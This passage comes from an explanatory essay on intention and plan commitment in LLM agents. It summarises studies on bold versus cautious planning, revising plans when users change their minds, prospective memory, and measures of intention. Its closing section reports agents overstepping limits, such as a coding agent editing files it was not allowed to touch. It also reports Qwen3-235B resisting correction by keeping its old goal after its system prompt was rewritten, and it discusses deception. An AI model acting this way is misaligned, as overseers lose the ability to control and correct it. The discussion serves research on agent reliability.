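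Keeping to the plan did not lead to success either. The agent completed no level of any game in 52 runs, with or without the store, and neither did the simpler agents Arjmandi compared it with. Testing Bratman's pragmatic case for stable plans would require repeating the experiment on a game the agent can sometimes win.

### How far ahead to commit

Marta left her route to the airport open for two months because she expected to know more later. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings can also choose between settling its plan now and waiting until it knows more. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as they can see, with bold agents, which guess the rest and plan all the way to the goal. In one task, the agent had to find a coin in a building with nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connected.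 The cautious agent planned a route to the next unexplored room, looked around and planned again, while the bold agent assumed a floor plan and replanned only when it walked into a wall.

With three models and 100 buildings, the two approaches succeeded about equally often. The cautious agents made far fewer failed moves. The bold agents needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model, but only when they had accurate statistics about the buildings, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83 per cent of cases. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and still failed more often. The researchers withheld the statistics from the cautious agents, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of committing to a long plan from the benefit of knowing more.

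The bold agents also treated likely connections almost as facts. This was clearest when the model wrote a formal description of the building for a separate planning program, which often included connections that were only statistically likely. If a route depends on five connections, each with an independent 83 per cent chance of being real, the whole route has only a 39 per cent chance of working (0.83⁵). The bold agents would have needed a precaution like the refundable ticket in Alonso's example, such as a second route.

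Huang and colleagues recommend bold plans where mistakes are easy to undo, as on a website with a back button, and cautious ones where they are not, as in a laboratory. They also tried a simple policy for changing how an agent plans, in which it starts boldly and turns cautious after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the plan itself, this policy reduced failed moves with almost no extra calls.

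Short plans are also risky if the agent chooses each step by how good it looks at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning in language models works this way. They tested models on questions that require following a chain of links through a database of facts, and set traps by including first links that looked promising but led nowhere useful. Models that took the best-looking link fell into 56 per cent of the traps and recovered from their first mistake only 5 per cent of the time. All the methods tested did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when the researchers forced a trap.

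Models fell into more of the traps (72 per cent) when they kept several candidate paths open, because they still ranked the paths by how good each step looked. The researchers' method, FLARE, simulates a few steps ahead, compares where the paths lead, takes one step and then plans again. It fell into 18 per cent of the traps and recovered from 30 per cent of first mistakes. In a simulated household, it completed 77.8 per cent of tasks, while a similar search that committed to a whole sequence of actions completed 73.5 per cent.

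The models that fell for traps resemble the Marta who lived by desire. They are stuck with their early choices only because of the consequences, not because they had settled on a plan. FLARE improves on them by looking ahead, but it reconsiders at every step, like the cautious agents in Tileworld. Constant reconsideration suits a setting where the database never changes and nobody else is relying on the agent's plan. FLARE also uses far more computation per step, and a major reason for commitment in Tileworld was the time that planning took.

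An agent should at least give up a goal once it believes the goal is out of reach, as even Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agents do. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among 50 and checked every action against a hidden formal model. Across 1,800 attempts with four models, agents recognised an impossible task less than 10 per cent of the time and almost never gave up on a possible one. This suggests that they persisted with impossible tasks mainly because they didn't recognise them as impossible.

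### When the user changes her mind

People also change their minds while an agent is working for them. Suppose Marta's agent has searched for hotels, narrowed the results to those near her sister's flat, and then to those with good ratings. She now writes that she would rather stay near the airport. The agent could start again, which would waste the original search, or carry on and give her hotels in the wrong area.

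Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, treats each finished step as something to keep, patch or discard. In Marta's hotel search, the search itself is still good, but the location filter no longer is. The list of well-rated hotels is harder to classify. That step looks sound by itself because Marta still wants good ratings, but every hotel on the list is in the wrong area. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own condition can always keep everything that is still valid and nothing that is out of date. The rule must also be based on the steps that came before.

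In 1,080 simulated changes to travel plans, the best possible reuse of earlier work saved 43 per cent compared with starting again. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of that saving when it judged the steps one at a time. When it judged only what kind of change the user had made, and ordinary code worked out which steps the change affected, it achieved the full saving on changes worded from a template and about 90 per cent of it on more natural wording. The code needs a record of which steps depend on which, like the links between means and ends in Marta's plan for Sunday.

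What an agent reads about its past also matters. In a trial with GPT-5 on other tasks, agents that kept their earlier results and the full message history succeeded 11 per cent of the time, no more often than agents that started again. Agents that kept these results but had only a short summary of what they had done and what remained succeeded 52 per cent of the time. This fits the suggestion that agents tend to continue whatever is in their record, although a shorter text may also be easier to use.

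### Remembering to act later

Some intentions have to wait for an occasion. If Marta asks an agent to send her slides to the conference once her co-author approves them, the agent may have to remember the request through days of other work. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, point out that remembering the request isn't enough. A message about revisions to the slides may remind the agent of the request when sending them would still be a mistake.

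Their system, Pro-Memory, stores the goal, the condition for acting on it and the messages that support it. When something relevant arrives, the model judges whether to act, find out more or wait, and only then works out exactly what to do. The system deletes a one-off intention after acting on it but keeps a recurring one, much as Marta's policy about late flights outlasts any single trip. Pro-Memory fixes the goal but leaves the response open, so it is closer to Bratman's partial plans than to human if-then plans, which specify the response in advance.

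In a test of delayed requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted when it should have 43 per cent of the time without a memory system and 70 per cent of the time with Pro-Memory, and its false alarm rate fell from 22.5 to 10 per cent. An ordinary memory system could make an agent's timing worse. One raised Claude Haiku's hit rate from 48 to 60 per cent but its false alarm rate from 57.5 to 84 per cent, apparently because the model treated a reminder of a request as a reason to carry it out. Pro-Memory's advantage over the best rival system was smaller, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rival gave slightly fewer false alarms.

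### Whether these agents intend anything

Engineers can build all of this without deciding whether the agents have intentions. That depends partly on which use of "intention" one has in mind.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define the intention *with which* an agent acts, and explicitly set aside intentions for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Alice waters her plants and gets her shoes wet. Suppose that growing plants are worth 5 to her and the effort of watering subtracts 1, so watering is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, doing nothing would be worth 5, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. If her shoes were sure to get wet anyway,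 doing nothing would still be worth 0, so she doesn't intend that outcome.

The researchers also give a behavioural version that can be applied without knowing what the agent values. If the agent changes what it does once an outcome is guaranteed, it intended that outcome. For example, GPT-4 told a user with signs of a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

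The test can go wrong when behaviour changes for another reason. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. More plausibly, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

Intentions for the future need a measure that covers a stretch of time. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, compares an agent's chance of reaching a goal with the chances under the best and worst ways of acting:

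intention quotient = (agent's chance − worst chance) ÷ (best chance − worst chance)

If the best way of acting would reach the goal 90 per cent of the time, the worst 10 per cent and the agent's own way 70 per cent, the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. An agent counts as committed if, from some point on, its quotient stays above a chosen threshold whenever the goal is neither almost out of reach nor almost certain. The agent may therefore give up on a hopeless goal and still count as committed.

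This measure could help an investigator decide whether a self-driving car's behaviour before an accident looked deliberate. But in its basic form it applies to agents with no memory, which choose each action from the present situation alone and so can't have settled anything in advance. The measure captures steady pursuit of a goal, which a stable desire can produce as well as an intention can. If the Marta who lived by desire happened to want Lisbon most every day, she would count as fully committed.

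Looking inside the model might help tell these apart. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions for representing the world from several philosophical theories. They consider separately whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions involve. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that current methods of matching internal states to beliefs or intentions are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine the two approaches. They compare an agent's route across a grid with the best possible route, and also examine the model's internal representations.

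In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview for the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams doubts that the question has a simple yes or no answer. Williams suggests that intentions involve a cluster of features, and that a system may have some without the others. A belief that there is beer in the fridge should fit the facts, whereas an intention to put beer there should lead the agent to change them. Williams looks for internal states in language models that direct behaviour in this way, and for signs of planning and commitment. Williams concludes that current models resemble intending agents in some respects but fall short in others.

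If intentions are whatever plays the role Bratman describes, a model and the external store that holds its plan might play that role together. A sceptic might say that such an agent only imitates intention, because the code holds the plan and makes the agent stick to it, while the model merely fills in the next step. Arjmandi's experiment gives this some support, since the agent showed no sign of the plan once the store was gone. But people also forget appointments when they lose their diaries, and nobody concludes that they never intended to keep them. A list that simply fixes the model's next move is more like the ropes that held Ulysses, but a plan that the model consults to find means and rule out conflicting options is much closer to what Marta has, whether or not anything in the agent should be called an intention.

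### Agents that hold too loosely or too firmly

Agents that drift from their goals are unreliable. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files but gradually starts changing others. Making agents steadier would help, but an agent that held firmly to a wrong goal would be more dangerous and might be harder to correct. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' poor hold on their goals currently limits the harm they could do by deceiving people, because an agent would also have to stick to a deceptive plan throughout a long task.

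The trading game suggests that these two faults can have a common source. Qwen3-235B drifted from its goal when it was given the record of another agent that had drifted, and it kept pursuing its old goal after the researchers rewrote its system prompt. In both cases it continued the behavior in the record. Making such an agent more consistent with its past could make both faults worse.

Developers want something closer to stability in Bratman's sense. For example, an investment agent should ignore a stakeholder's complaint but obey a new system prompt, and GPT-5.1 did both. However, the prompt in that game always made the right goal fairly clear. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may treat a justified correction as one more pressure to resist.
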